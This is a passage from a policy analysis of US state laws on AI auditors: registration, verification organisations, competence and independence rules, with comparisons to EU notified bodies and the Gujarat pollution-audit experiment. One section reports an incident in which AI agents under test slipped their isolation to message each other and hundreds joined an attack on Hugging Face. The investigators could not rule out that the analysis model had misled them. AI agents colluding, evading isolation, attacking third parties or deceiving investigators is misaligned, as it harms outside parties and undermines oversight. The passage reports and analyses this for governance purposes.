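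SB 813 requires more of an auditor that wants to become an independent verification organisation (IVO). Under the text on CalMatters, each application must contain the applicant's qualifications; evidence that the applicant meets the agency's criteria; the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use; and any documents the agency needs to check that this information is accurate. AB 1405 has no equivalent to the requirement for supporting documents.

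When it writes its criteria, the agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess risks and choose suitable metrics, whether it employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical expertise, and whether it can manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies it assesses. The words "otherwise engages" let small organisations bring in a virologist for one assessment without employing one all year.

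The law doesn't say how the agency should measure expertise. Degrees and publications are easy to count, but they don't show that a team can find a dangerous ability that a model's developer has missed. A practical test would be more convincing. American regulators already use one for medical laboratories, which receive samples whose contents the tester knows and can lose permission to run a test if they keep getting the results wrong. The agency could give applicants a model with several planted weaknesses and see how many they find. It would need technical staff or an outside laboratory to build the test.

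California also has no source of money for judging whether an applicant is an expert. The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have let the state charge applicants a fee, but the enacted law doesn't mention one. AB 1405's fees can only pay for collecting forms for its registry, which is easier and less expensive than judging expertise.

### Competent teams, competent firms and licensed accountants

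California and Illinois define competence differently. California's rule applies to the team assigned to an audit, so a firm that employs many AI specialists still breaks the rule if it sends a team with none. Illinois tests the firm itself. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, demonstrated competence includes experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

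Under a literal reading of the Illinois wording, a large firm that once hired a frontier safety expert for a month has some of the required experience, even if the expert has left. A new company founded by ten leading researchers may have none, because it has never employed anyone else. Courts would probably read the test more sensibly, since the auditor must also be competent to perform the audit. Still, Illinois could improve the test by adopting California's rule about the people assigned to the audit.

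California treats licensed accountants separately. An accountant or accounting firm with a valid California licence or permit still has to register, but the law deems it to satisfy the rules on what an audit report must contain if the report covers the required subjects and the firm follows its profession's standards. A similar provision deems it to satisfy the rules on independence, objectivity and integrity. (The official summary of AB 1405 says the report provision is about reporting information to the agency, but the rule it refers to covers the report that the auditor gives to the auditee.)

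Accountants are deemed to satisfy certain rules, including the one on a team's collective skills. This leaves only a small loophole, because the accounting profession's attestation standards already require the partner in charge to be satisfied that the team and any outside specialists together have the necessary competence, including knowledge of the subject. An accounting firm that sent only tax specialists to audit a frontier developer would break those standards and so lose the benefit of the provision.

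The provision is harder to defend for future rules. Any further competence standards the agency adopts belong to the same list, so accountants are deemed to satisfy those too. Suppose the agency decided in 2030 that anyone auditing a frontier developer must have a team member who has run tests on frontier models. A specialist AI auditor would have to comply, but an accounting firm could rely on its profession's more general standards. The Legislature could fix this by limiting the provision to the rules in the statute itself.

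### Three hypothetical applicants

*All three applicants are invented.* Each wants to audit Northway, the imaginary developer whose safety committee must approve every model before release.

Pruitt Dale is an accounting firm with a California permit. It has audited software companies' security controls for 20 years and recently hired two engineers who used to build fraud-detection software. Ashby Evaluations is a nonprofit with a staff of 30. It has measured the hacking abilities of frontier models for four developers but has never audited a company's records. The AI safety laboratory at Bayfield University has 12 researchers and doctoral students, who invent and publish tests for deceptive behaviour in frontier models.

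| | Pruitt Dale (accounting firm) | Ashby Evaluations (nonprofit evaluator) | Bayfield laboratory (university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it register in California? | Yes | Yes | Probably, through the university |
| Is it competent to do a covered audit of Northway? | It can trace the records, but needs someone who understands frontier models | It understands the tests, but needs someone who can audit records | Much like Ashby, with less experience of working for clients |
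| Does it pass the Illinois test? | Not until it has hired or contracted with frontier safety experts | Yes on technical expertise, doubtful on auditing | Yes on technical expertise, very doubtful on auditing |
| Could it become an IVO? | Unlikely, since it has no methods of its own for measuring AI risk | A strong candidate | A good candidate for the risks it studies |

The registry will accept all three, so a customer can't tell them apart by registration alone. The filings may help, because Pruitt Dale's operating procedure would cite accounting standards and Ashby's would describe its hacking tests. But the customer would need some expertise to interpret them.

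Bayfield's position is unclear because the two California laws define an AI auditor differently. SB 813's definition names academic institutions and nonprofits, while AB 1405's covers only "a person, partnership, or corporation". The narrower wording is probably an oversight and usually harmless, since most nonprofits and private universities are corporations. The laboratory is not a separate legal body, so the university would have to register and take responsibility for the audit, and some universities might decide the risk was not worth the fee.

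None of the three could do the whole job well alone, but Pruitt Dale and Ashby could do it together. Pruitt Dale would match each release to a dated approval, and Ashby would check that Northway describes the test logs accurately. Illinois explicitly counts expertise a firm has under contract, and California's rule on collective skills seems to allow the same. In California, Ashby should probably register too, because the ban applies to anyone who conducts a covered audit and the law doesn't address subcontractors.

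### Virginia's licence that became a study

Virginia came closest to a true licence. The February 2026 version of *House Bill No. 797* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) would have required anyone acting as an IVO in the state to hold a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA). Developers would not have had to use an IVO.

An applicant had to name the risks it meant to verify. For each risk it had to propose an acceptable level, indicators and targets, as under the January 2026 version of SB 813, and a way to check that models kept meeting them. It also had to describe its staff's qualifications, its funding and the safeguards it would demand from developers. VITA could grant the licence if the applicant was independent of the AI industry as a whole and its plan was adequate to reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

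The bill's best feature was partial licensing. If VITA found a plan adequate for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, the licence would be explicitly limited to cyberattacks. A laboratory like Bayfield's could have been licensed for the one thing it did well, and customers would have known not to rely on it for anything else. California's agency could write the same limits into its IVO designations, although SB 813 doesn't require it to.

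But the bill would have given VITA the difficult job of judging whether an applicant's definition of acceptable risk was really acceptable, with help from an advisory council of up to 12 unpaid citizens and the Attorney General. VITA has about 350 staff and mostly runs the state government's computers, networks and technology contracts, according to meeting papers published with the Joint Commission on Technology and Science's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026).

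On 24 February a Senate committee proposed replacing the whole scheme with a study, and that version became law. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that also sponsored SB 813, reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0 and called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. That is a generous way to describe a bill that lost its licensing scheme. (Anyone looking the bill up should be careful: LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) marks it as enacted but still summarises the licensing version.)

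The law gave the study to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a body of the state legislature. The commission had to consider how serious the risks are, whether anyone can measure them, which standards and test methods exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If it favoured a framework, it also had to say whether licensing was feasible and whether VITA or another agency could run it. The commission planned to hire a university to help, but Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) shows a budget of $25,000, which is small for research on six large questions.

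The report was due on 1 November 2026, but the commission does not appear to have published it by early December. The commission's last scheduled meeting of the year was on 4 November, so the report may just be late.

News from October makes VITA less likely to get the job. *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that a state watchdog found Virginia had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. An agency struggling to oversee the state's own use of AI is a poor choice to judge other people's risk assessments. But Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored HB 797, said that Virginia would regulate AI in 2027, according to *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026), so a licensing bill could return whatever the study concludes.

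TechNet's letter, which the Assembly committee's staff quote, raised two related ideas, Ohio's IVO proposal (HB 628) and Connecticut's pilot programme (in SB 5). A pilot is a sensible way to start because a state can watch a few auditors at work before deciding what to require of the rest.

### How Europe approves its certifiers

The European Union has relied for decades on private certifiers to check products such as medical devices and lifts before they go on sale. A national authority approves each certifier and notifies the European Commission, so these certifiers are called notified bodies. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies will also check some high-risk AI, namely some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside check, as many medical devices do. Companies assess most other high-risk systems themselves, and notified bodies have no role in approving general-purpose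 models.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, an organisation that wants to become a notified body applies to the authority in its own country and names the types of AI system it wants to assess. It must show that it is independent of the companies it will check and has enough permanent staff who understand the relevant systems and data. It must also be able to judge the work of any subcontractor and have liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability.

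The applicant can prove much of this with an accreditation certificate. The national authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it relied on other documents. If nobody objects, the organisation can start work, and the Commission gives it a number and adds it to a public list. An organisation therefore gets its European number after it has been examined, whereas an auditor in California will get one at the start of its record. The national authority must keep monitoring the notified body and can restrict or withdraw its approval.

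A separate system covers certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in 2025, sets out what certifiers must be able to do. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers, including what auditors need to know and how much time an audit needs. National accreditors, such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, check certifiers by reading their procedures, visiting their offices and watching their staff audit a real client. Accreditors also review one another's work.

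California could use this existing system. An accredited certifier has shown that it can audit a company's management of AI, which is close to what a covered AI audit requires. The agency could therefore treat accreditation as strong evidence in an IVO application and spend its own time on skills the accreditors don't test, such as judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Accreditation and official approval can also fail badly. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. Several hundred thousand women around the world received its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier officially approved as a notified body, had assessed PIP's quality system since 1997. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. Every visit was announced, and staff hid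 the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud when they inspected the factory in March 2010.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have caught PIP if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or inspect business records, but that they had to do what was necessary once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's federal court then rejected the patient's claim. But in 2021 a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

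TÜV Rheinland was able to assess a quality system, which is all its approval meant, but patients took the approval as a sign that someone had checked what was in the implants. Buyers of AI could make the same mistake with an approved IVO. A developer that knew when the auditor was coming could hide a risky internal model, much as PIP hid its silicone.

Europe responded by making approval stricter, and then ran short of certifiers. Experts from other countries began to help check notified bodies, and a 2017 law required every notified body for medical devices to apply again. Only about 20 had approval when the law took effect in 2021. Because of the backlog, the EU gave many manufacturers several more years to comply in 2023. A state that set strict requirements for AI auditors from the start could face the same shortage, with far fewer candidates to draw on.

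### The supply of auditors

The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois law partly because there were no certified auditors, audit methods or established safety standards, according to *Show Your Work* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The centre considers this objection weak because the law gives auditors until 2028 to prepare.

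Some supporters of audits agree that there is a shortage of qualified auditors. In a Korea Times column, *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski write that Illinois requires the services of a profession that does not exist. They say large accounting firms know how to audit controls but still have to adapt their methods to frontier AI. Evaluation laboratories have the technical knowledge, but they test models instead of attesting to compliance, and many have research ties to the developers. Standards bodies write methods but don't do audits. The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company, so they would benefit if states built up the profession, but their account of the gaps seems right.

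The shortage of auditors is narrower than the trade associations suggest. Companies already sell audits of AI systems, and one of them, BABL AI, supported AB 1405 in 2025 (Werner 2025, *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). Very few people, however, can both audit a company's records and understand the most advanced models.

Supporters hope that official recognition will help to create a profession of AI auditors. The Malackowskis point to Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, and to the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession around company accounts. Underwriters Laboratories shows that a profession can grow without the state, since the demand for its tests came from insurers. The Securities Acts support their argument less well, because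 New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, and Congress could therefore rely on a profession almost 40 years old when it made audits compulsory. If anything, that history supports the trade associations, who want the profession to exist before audits are required.

A registry alone probably won't do much to create a profession. It lists auditors publicly and lets customers compare their methods, but it doesn't train anyone or create demand for audits. There are also few frontier developers. If ten of them each paid $1 million for an annual audit, the market would be worth $10 million a year, about as much as the highest estimate for running California's registry. That might support a few specialist teams but not a large profession. Most of the registry's auditors will therefore have to earn their living auditing other kinds of AI, such as hiring software or companion chatbots,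 so lawmakers should not assume that a long list means many people can audit a frontier developer.

IVO designation could help a young evaluator without a well-known name win clients. It would help even more if the agency published the questions it asks applicants and its reasons for rejecting some, so that others could learn what they lack. Anthropic has proposed public funding for evaluators, which would help them cover their costs and hire staff.

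### Illinois audits before California's registry

| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The Act takes effect | |
| 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers must start hiring an auditor every year | Deadline for the agency's IVO criteria and application process |
| During 2028 | Auditors carry out the first compulsory audits | The agency may designate its first IVOs, but has no deadline for doing so |
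| 1 January 2029 | The second year of audits begins | The registry opens, and the ban on unregistered covered audits begins |

According to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol from 1 January 2027. That was a year before the Illinois requirement, but California has since moved its date back by two years. Developers will therefore choose their first Illinois auditors with no public list to consult, and perhaps with no IVOs either. They will probably pick well-known accounting firms or evaluators they have worked with before, and those auditors will have a head start when the registry opens.

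California can use the delay to learn from audits in Illinois, which requires developers to publish redacted audit reports that describe the auditor's methods and list the people involved. If enough reports appear during 2028, California's agency can see which kinds of team did good work before it decides what else to require of registered auditors.

It is less clear whether an auditor who only does audits required by Illinois will have to register in California. "State law" in AB 1405 presumably means California's law, but an Illinois auditor examines mostly the same controls that SB 53 requires. AB 1405 says it does not affect audits required under another law that "becomes operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter". The Illinois audit requirement becomes operative in 2028, after AB 1405 takes effect in January 2027 but before California's ban begins, so whether this provision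 covers Illinois audits depends on which date counts. An auditor with a Californian client would be wise to register anyway.

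## Keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them

A developer normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and California and Illinois have both left this arrangement in place. Even a competent auditor therefore has a reason to go easy on its client if it wants to be hired again next year. Illinois's SB 315 deals with this mostly by restricting the developer, which may not hire an auditor with certain connections to it, while California's AB 1405 restricts the auditor. SB 813 mostly gives the Government Operations Agency a list of things to consider before it designates an independent verification organisation (IVO), so its effect depends on criteria that the agency has until 2028 to write.

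Because AB 1405's registry doesn't open until 2029, auditors will do the first compulsory audits under Illinois's rules alone.

### Financial interests

An auditor that owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the share price, and an auditor that has taken a developer's investment has to worry about displeasing a shareholder. In the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, SB 315 covers both cases by barring a developer from retaining an auditor if either one "has a financial interest in the other party". The Act sets no minimum, so a single share seems to be enough to rule out an auditor.

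But the Act doesn't define a financial interest, and the ban names the audit firm without mentioning the people who work there. If the lead auditor personally owned $200,000 of the developer's shares, the firm could probably still do the audit as long as its report disclosed the conflict. A rule in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) would close this gap. Apollo, which evaluates frontier models for a fee, takes anyone with a financial interest in a developer off evaluations of that developer. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

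An earlier draft of AB 1405, which CalMatters preserves, banned any financial interest apart from the audit fee. The enacted law covers any financial, business, employment or other "interest or relationship", but it bars an auditor from a covered audit only if that connection is likely to make the auditor less independent. A lead auditor's marriage to the developer's head of safety, which the draft didn't cover, could now be a problem, but a small shareholding might not be.

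SB 813 requires the agency to consider whether an IVO can identify and manage its conflicts of interest and keep financial relationships from affecting its judgment. Managing a conflict is easier than avoiding one, so an IVO with a developer among its investors could argue that keeping the investor out of its decisions is enough, unless the agency's criteria rule that out.

### Payment tied to the result

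A developer could offer its auditor a bonus for a clean report. SB 315 forbids developers to condition "any payment or the amount of any payment" on the results, and SB 813 uses the same words to stop IVOs from accepting such terms. SB 813 also refers to payment at "reasonable market rates", which matters because a developer can buy goodwill with an overly generous flat fee.

AB 1405 does not explicitly ban fees that depend on the audit's result. A bonus for a clean report would almost certainly fail the law's general test of independence and would be hard to describe as reasonable compensation. An explicit ban would still be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to argue about whether the bonus was likely to impair the auditor's judgment.

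None of the laws addresses the unspoken understanding that a critical report may lose the auditor future work. A developer can pay the full fee for such a report and hire someone else the following year, without explaining the change to anyone. Because the Illinois audit is annual, a developer can do this every year. An American public company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the old auditor, who can publicly dispute the company's account. A similar rule for AI audits would cost almost nothing and would make it more embarrassing to drop an auditor for being strict.

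### Auditing one's own work

AB 1405 bans an auditor from evaluating any system, process, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated for the auditee". It matters that the ban covers assessments because a few organisations do much of the outside testing in AI. Suppose Ashby Evaluations, the invented nonprofit from the earlier examples, tests whether Northway's new model can write attack code. Ashby couldn't later do an audit that requires it to judge the quality of that test, but it could still audit how Northway protects its model weights.

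The boundary is less clear for advice. Under both AB 1405 and SB 315, an auditor that finds a weakness should suggest improvements where appropriate. If the developer follows the suggestion, the same auditor may have to judge the result the next year. Recommending harder tests in general terms probably doesn't count as materially designing them, but writing the test procedure for the developer probably does.

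Illinois has no specific rule against a consultancy writing a developer's frontier AI framework and then auditing whether the developer followed it. The Act requires an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards, and a court might read those words as banning self-review, since accountants have long had such a ban. But a developer could reply that no standard for frontier AI audits is generally accepted yet. SB 813 leaves the matter to the agency's criteria on conflicts of interest.

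Even under AB 1405, an auditor can sell unrelated services to the developer it audits. A firm could earn $1 million from auditing a developer and $5 million from building that developer's payroll software. This would be unlawful only if the relationship was likely to impair the firm's independence, and a firm with $5 million at stake would probably find reasons to think it wasn't.

### Moving between auditor and developer

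The part of AB 1405 that changed most in drafting concerns people who move between the two sides.

| Situation | Before the redraft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the auditee after the audit | Not for 12 months | Allowed immediately |
| Looking for a job there during the audit | No explicit rule | Banned, including negotiating for one |
| Auditing a former employer | Not for 12 months | Not for 12 months, if the person had material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit |

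An auditor who hopes to work for Northway can now write a lenient report and apply for a job there days after signing it. The ban on job-hunting during the audit does little to prevent this, because the auditor can impress a future employer without mentioning a job.

The draft rule banned "an enrolled AI auditor" from accepting employment, but it defined an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so it was unclear whether the ban covered a firm's individual employees. The enacted rule clearly applies to each individual conducting the audit. The draft also had to override the California statute that voids most agreements restricting where people can work.

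A 12-month ban would also have been hard on the specialists. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, says METR competes directly with frontier developers for staff. Someone who audited four developers in one year would have been barred from working for four of the field's main employers, and evaluators would have found it harder to recruit. This is a reasonable argument for the redraft, although it does not appear as a stated reason.

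The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, has a better solution. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or one of its top finance officers within a year, the audit firm can't audit that company. The person is free to take the job, and the firm bears the cost by losing the client. California's agency could adopt a similar rule for, say, a developer's head of safety, because AB 1405 lets it add professional standards on independence. (Licensed accountants would follow their profession's own rules instead.)

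SB 813 and SB 315 have no rules on job moves between auditors and the companies they audit. In Illinois, the audit report must disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved", which should include a pending job offer but is less likely to include a vague hope of getting one.

### Control by the developer

SB 813 addresses control most directly by requiring the agency to consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" and is otherwise free from that party's control in reaching conclusions. AB 1405 requires the auditor to use impartial judgment from planning the audit through reporting its findings. Both bills make the auditor responsible for staying independent, and neither prohibits developers from pressuring auditors.

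Illinois gives auditors a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it also lets developers impose security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting note-taking and copying. Developers have good reasons for such rules, because a careless auditor could leak information that helps someone steal a model. But an auditor without notes or copies would have trouble defending a critical report if the developer disputed it. The restrictions would also be a problem for an auditor registered in California, because AB 1405 requires it to keep the evidence for its results for ten years.

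### Rules in older audit laws

Two older systems have independence rules that the AI laws lack. Sarbanes-Oxley covers the auditors of American public companies. Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of how online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU manage risks and meet their other duties under the Act.

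| Issue | Sarbanes-Oxley | Article 37 | AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting for the auditee | Bans a list of services, including bookkeeping and designing financial computer systems; others need approval from the company's audit committee | No other services on the audited matters for 12 months before and 12 months after the audit | AB 1405 bans auditing one's own work, but there is no general limit |
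| Rotation | The partners who lead and review the audit must change after five years, but the firm can stay | The firm must change after ten consecutive years | None |
| Who hires the auditor | A committee of directors who are independent of management | The platform | The developer |
| Interference | Company officers may not improperly influence the auditor | The platform may not hamper or unduly influence the audit | No explicit ban |

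Limits on consulting look the most useful of these. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million, of which about $27 million was for work other than the audit, so an honest report would have endangered both incomes. Article 37's version would suit AI well because it covers only services related to the audit. An accounting firm could still do a developer's taxes, but Ashby would have to choose between testing Northway's models and auditing its safety procedures. However, few organisations can do either job, and this rule would give each developer fewer to choose from.

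Rotating audit firms is harder to justify. A new firm brings a fresh perspective, but it also needs time to learn how the developer works, and there may not be another qualified firm to take over. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) note in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that Congress did not adopt mandatory rotation of audit firms in 2002, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of it. Changing only the person in charge of the audit, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires, would be more practical for AI.

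Having independent directors hire the auditor would also help. The executives who decide when to release a model have the most to lose from a critical audit, so they shouldn't decide whether to rehire the auditor.

### METR and the Hugging Face incident

METR illustrates how an evaluator can stay independent of AI companies, and the limits of that independence. It is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the EU's AI Office. According to METR, it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models for free.

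In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At OpenAI's invitation, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days investigating at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

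In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) connected the inquiry with SB 813 and drew attention to the roughly $400,000 of OpenAI credits the inquiry had used. METR gives the same figure as a rough estimate, but says it took no payment for the work. The credits, which METR couldn't have spent on salaries or rent, let the investigators use GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help them read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

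So the $400,000 was not much of an inducement, although Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic frontier audit might cost that much in total. METR's dependence on OpenAI for its tools seems more worrying. OpenAI had to raise METR's rate limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and turn off safety filters that were blocking the analysis. The model had also taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues admitted that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

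OpenAI also had considerable control over the inquiry. It set the dates that METR could investigate and added one of the seven agreed questions. The effectiveness of its safeguards and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope. METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI's comments on drafts led METR to correct errors and to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

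METR was unusually frank about how this affected it. It wrote that it wanted to keep good relations with developers and avoid discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that these concerns influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions and said that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to them. OpenAI also deserves some credit for twice inviting the investigators back and giving them much more data after they pointed out gaps. But one reader, commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

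None of the three laws governed this inquiry, which investigated an incident rather than auditing compliance. If METR had done an audit or an IVO assessment on the same terms, the laws would probably have applied as follows.

| Term | SB 315 | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 of free credits | Probably allowed, since credits for doing the work give METR no stake in OpenAI | Probably allowed as reasonable compensation | Allowed as payment, but relying on them might count as operational dependence |
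| Developer chooses the dates and questions | Not allowed if this leaves out anything the Act requires the auditor to check | Probably allowed, if the report discloses what the auditor did not assess | Doubtful, since the developer may gain control over the conclusions |
| Developer can redact anything not public | Not allowed: redactions must protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or comply with a law | No rule, because the law doesn't require anyone to publish the report | No rule on publishing an assessment |
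| Auditor changes the tone after comments | No explicit rule | Allowed if the auditor is using its own judgment | Allowed if the auditor remains free to refuse |

The agency will have to decide what "operational dependence" means. A literal reading could disqualify every evaluator of a closed model, because only the developer can provide access to it. A more sensible rule would let evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model under investigation, but discourage them from relying on the developer's products to analyse the evidence. METR might have run an openly available model on OpenAI's computers instead. That model would probably have analysed the evidence less well, but it would not have been one of the models under investigation.

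### A hypothetical auditor with one large client

*The figures in this example are invented.* Ashby Evaluations earns $6 million a year, of which $3.6 million (60 percent) comes from Northway. Northway pays $1 million for its annual compliance audit and $2.6 million for tests of its new models. If Northway left, Ashby might have to dismiss 18 of its 30 staff.

Illinois probably allows this. "Financial interest" usually means something like shares or a loan, and the Act expressly permits payment for services. Almost every paid auditor would break the law if the term also covered an interest in a client's future business, though one could argue that Ashby has such an interest in Northway. Ashby's report would have to describe how it manages conflicts of interest, but it's unclear whether it would have to mention the 60 percent.

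AB 1405 gives a better argument against Ashby. The law protects reasonable compensation for "performing a covered AI audit", which covers the $1 million but not the $2.6 million for testing. The testing contract is a business relationship that provides almost half of Ashby's income, and it is reasonable to expect that to make an auditor less independent. But the law sets no threshold, so Ashby could dispute this until the agency or a court decided. Ashby also couldn't audit its own tests, whatever share of its income came from Northway.

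As an IVO, Ashby would have to persuade the agency that its financial relationships didn't affect its judgment. SB 813 lists "operational or management dependence" as a separate problem but leaves out financial dependence, the obvious problem here. Ashby would also have to report each year any changes in its funding that bear on its independence, so the agency and the Legislature would find out if Northway's share of that funding had grown from 30 percent to 60 percent.

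Under EU law, when a listed company, bank or insurer has provided more than 15 percent of its financial auditor's fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the risk to its independence with the company's audit committee. If the share stays above 15 percent, the committee can keep the auditor for at most two more years. Ashby is at four times the 15 percent level. However, a 15 percent limit would be very hard on specialist AI auditors, since a firm with four equal clients gets 25 percent of its income from each. The work would go to large accounting firms, which know less about frontier models.

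A client's share of the whole firm's revenue can also be misleading. Enron provided less than 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a huge client for the Houston office that audited it. The people who decided how hard to push Enron would have lost the account themselves. For AI audits, it would be better to start by making auditors publish each developer's share of their income, for both the firm and the team doing the audit. A limit on that share could follow once there are enough auditors to make it realistic.

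Apollo Research asks developers for market-rate fees and rejects any that depend on the outcome. Its published rules don't include a limit on how much of its income can come from one client.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants that could cause serious pollution have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

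The system already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could bar auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants told Duflo and colleagues that they could buy a report for as little as $200. The average price was well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

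For two years, beginning in 2009, Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants in the other group paid about 24,000 on average.
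- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely showed a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report false compliance. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much pollution varied between plants. The dirtiest plants improved the most, probably because the regulator punished the worst violations most severely.

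In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant had no say in whether they got paid. The new system therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed, though there is some separate evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The experiment lasted only two years, and about 30 percent of the plants filed no audit in a typical year. As Duflo and colleagues acknowledge, the results could also differ in another country or industry.

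The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that the way auditors get paid can corrupt their reports, but weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for frontier AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney ten days later and compare both readings with a legal limit. An auditor's opinion on whether an AI developer followed its framework is much harder to recheck, and there may be no agreed right answer. Gujarat could also choose at random from dozens of audit firms, a larger pool than frontier AI has.

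### Can reputation replace these rules?

Defenders of paid auditors reply that auditors stay honest to protect their reputations, and Arthur Andersen's collapse shows that a damaged reputation can ruin a firm.

Gujarat shows the weakness in this argument, which is that auditors' reputations matter only to the people who hire them. The plants wanted auditors who would report them as meeting the limits, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

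Ashby's hypothetical accounts help show why a client's size matters. Suppose Northway has a 30 percent chance of leaving if it gets a harsh report, and Ashby will lose all its clients if anyone catches it writing a soft one.

| Northway's share of Ashby's $6 million income | Expected loss from a harsh report | Chance of getting caught at which honesty starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | $1.08 million | 18 percent |
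| 10 percent | $180,000 | 3 percent |

Many auditors would be honest anyway, and a realistic calculation would include future years. But the example suggests that concern for its reputation can keep a firm with many clients honest even when it is unlikely to get caught, while a firm like Ashby needs someone to check its work.

Frontier AI auditors have one advantage over those in Gujarat. Illinois requires developers to publish redacted audit reports, so customers, insurers and journalists will be able to read them. In Gujarat the regulator hardly looked at the reports because it assumed they were unreliable. Some AI evaluators also depend on donors and governments who want them to be strict. METR, for example, would probably lose much of its support if people thought it was protecting OpenAI.

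But publication only helps if readers can tell a good audit from a bad one. Two reports can both conclude that a developer substantially complied, even if one took months of careful work and the other relied on a week of undemanding interviews. Without repeat checks, readers may not learn which audit was careful until something goes wrong. Reputation can therefore support the independence rules, but it can't replace them in a market with so few buyers.

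### Pooled and public funding

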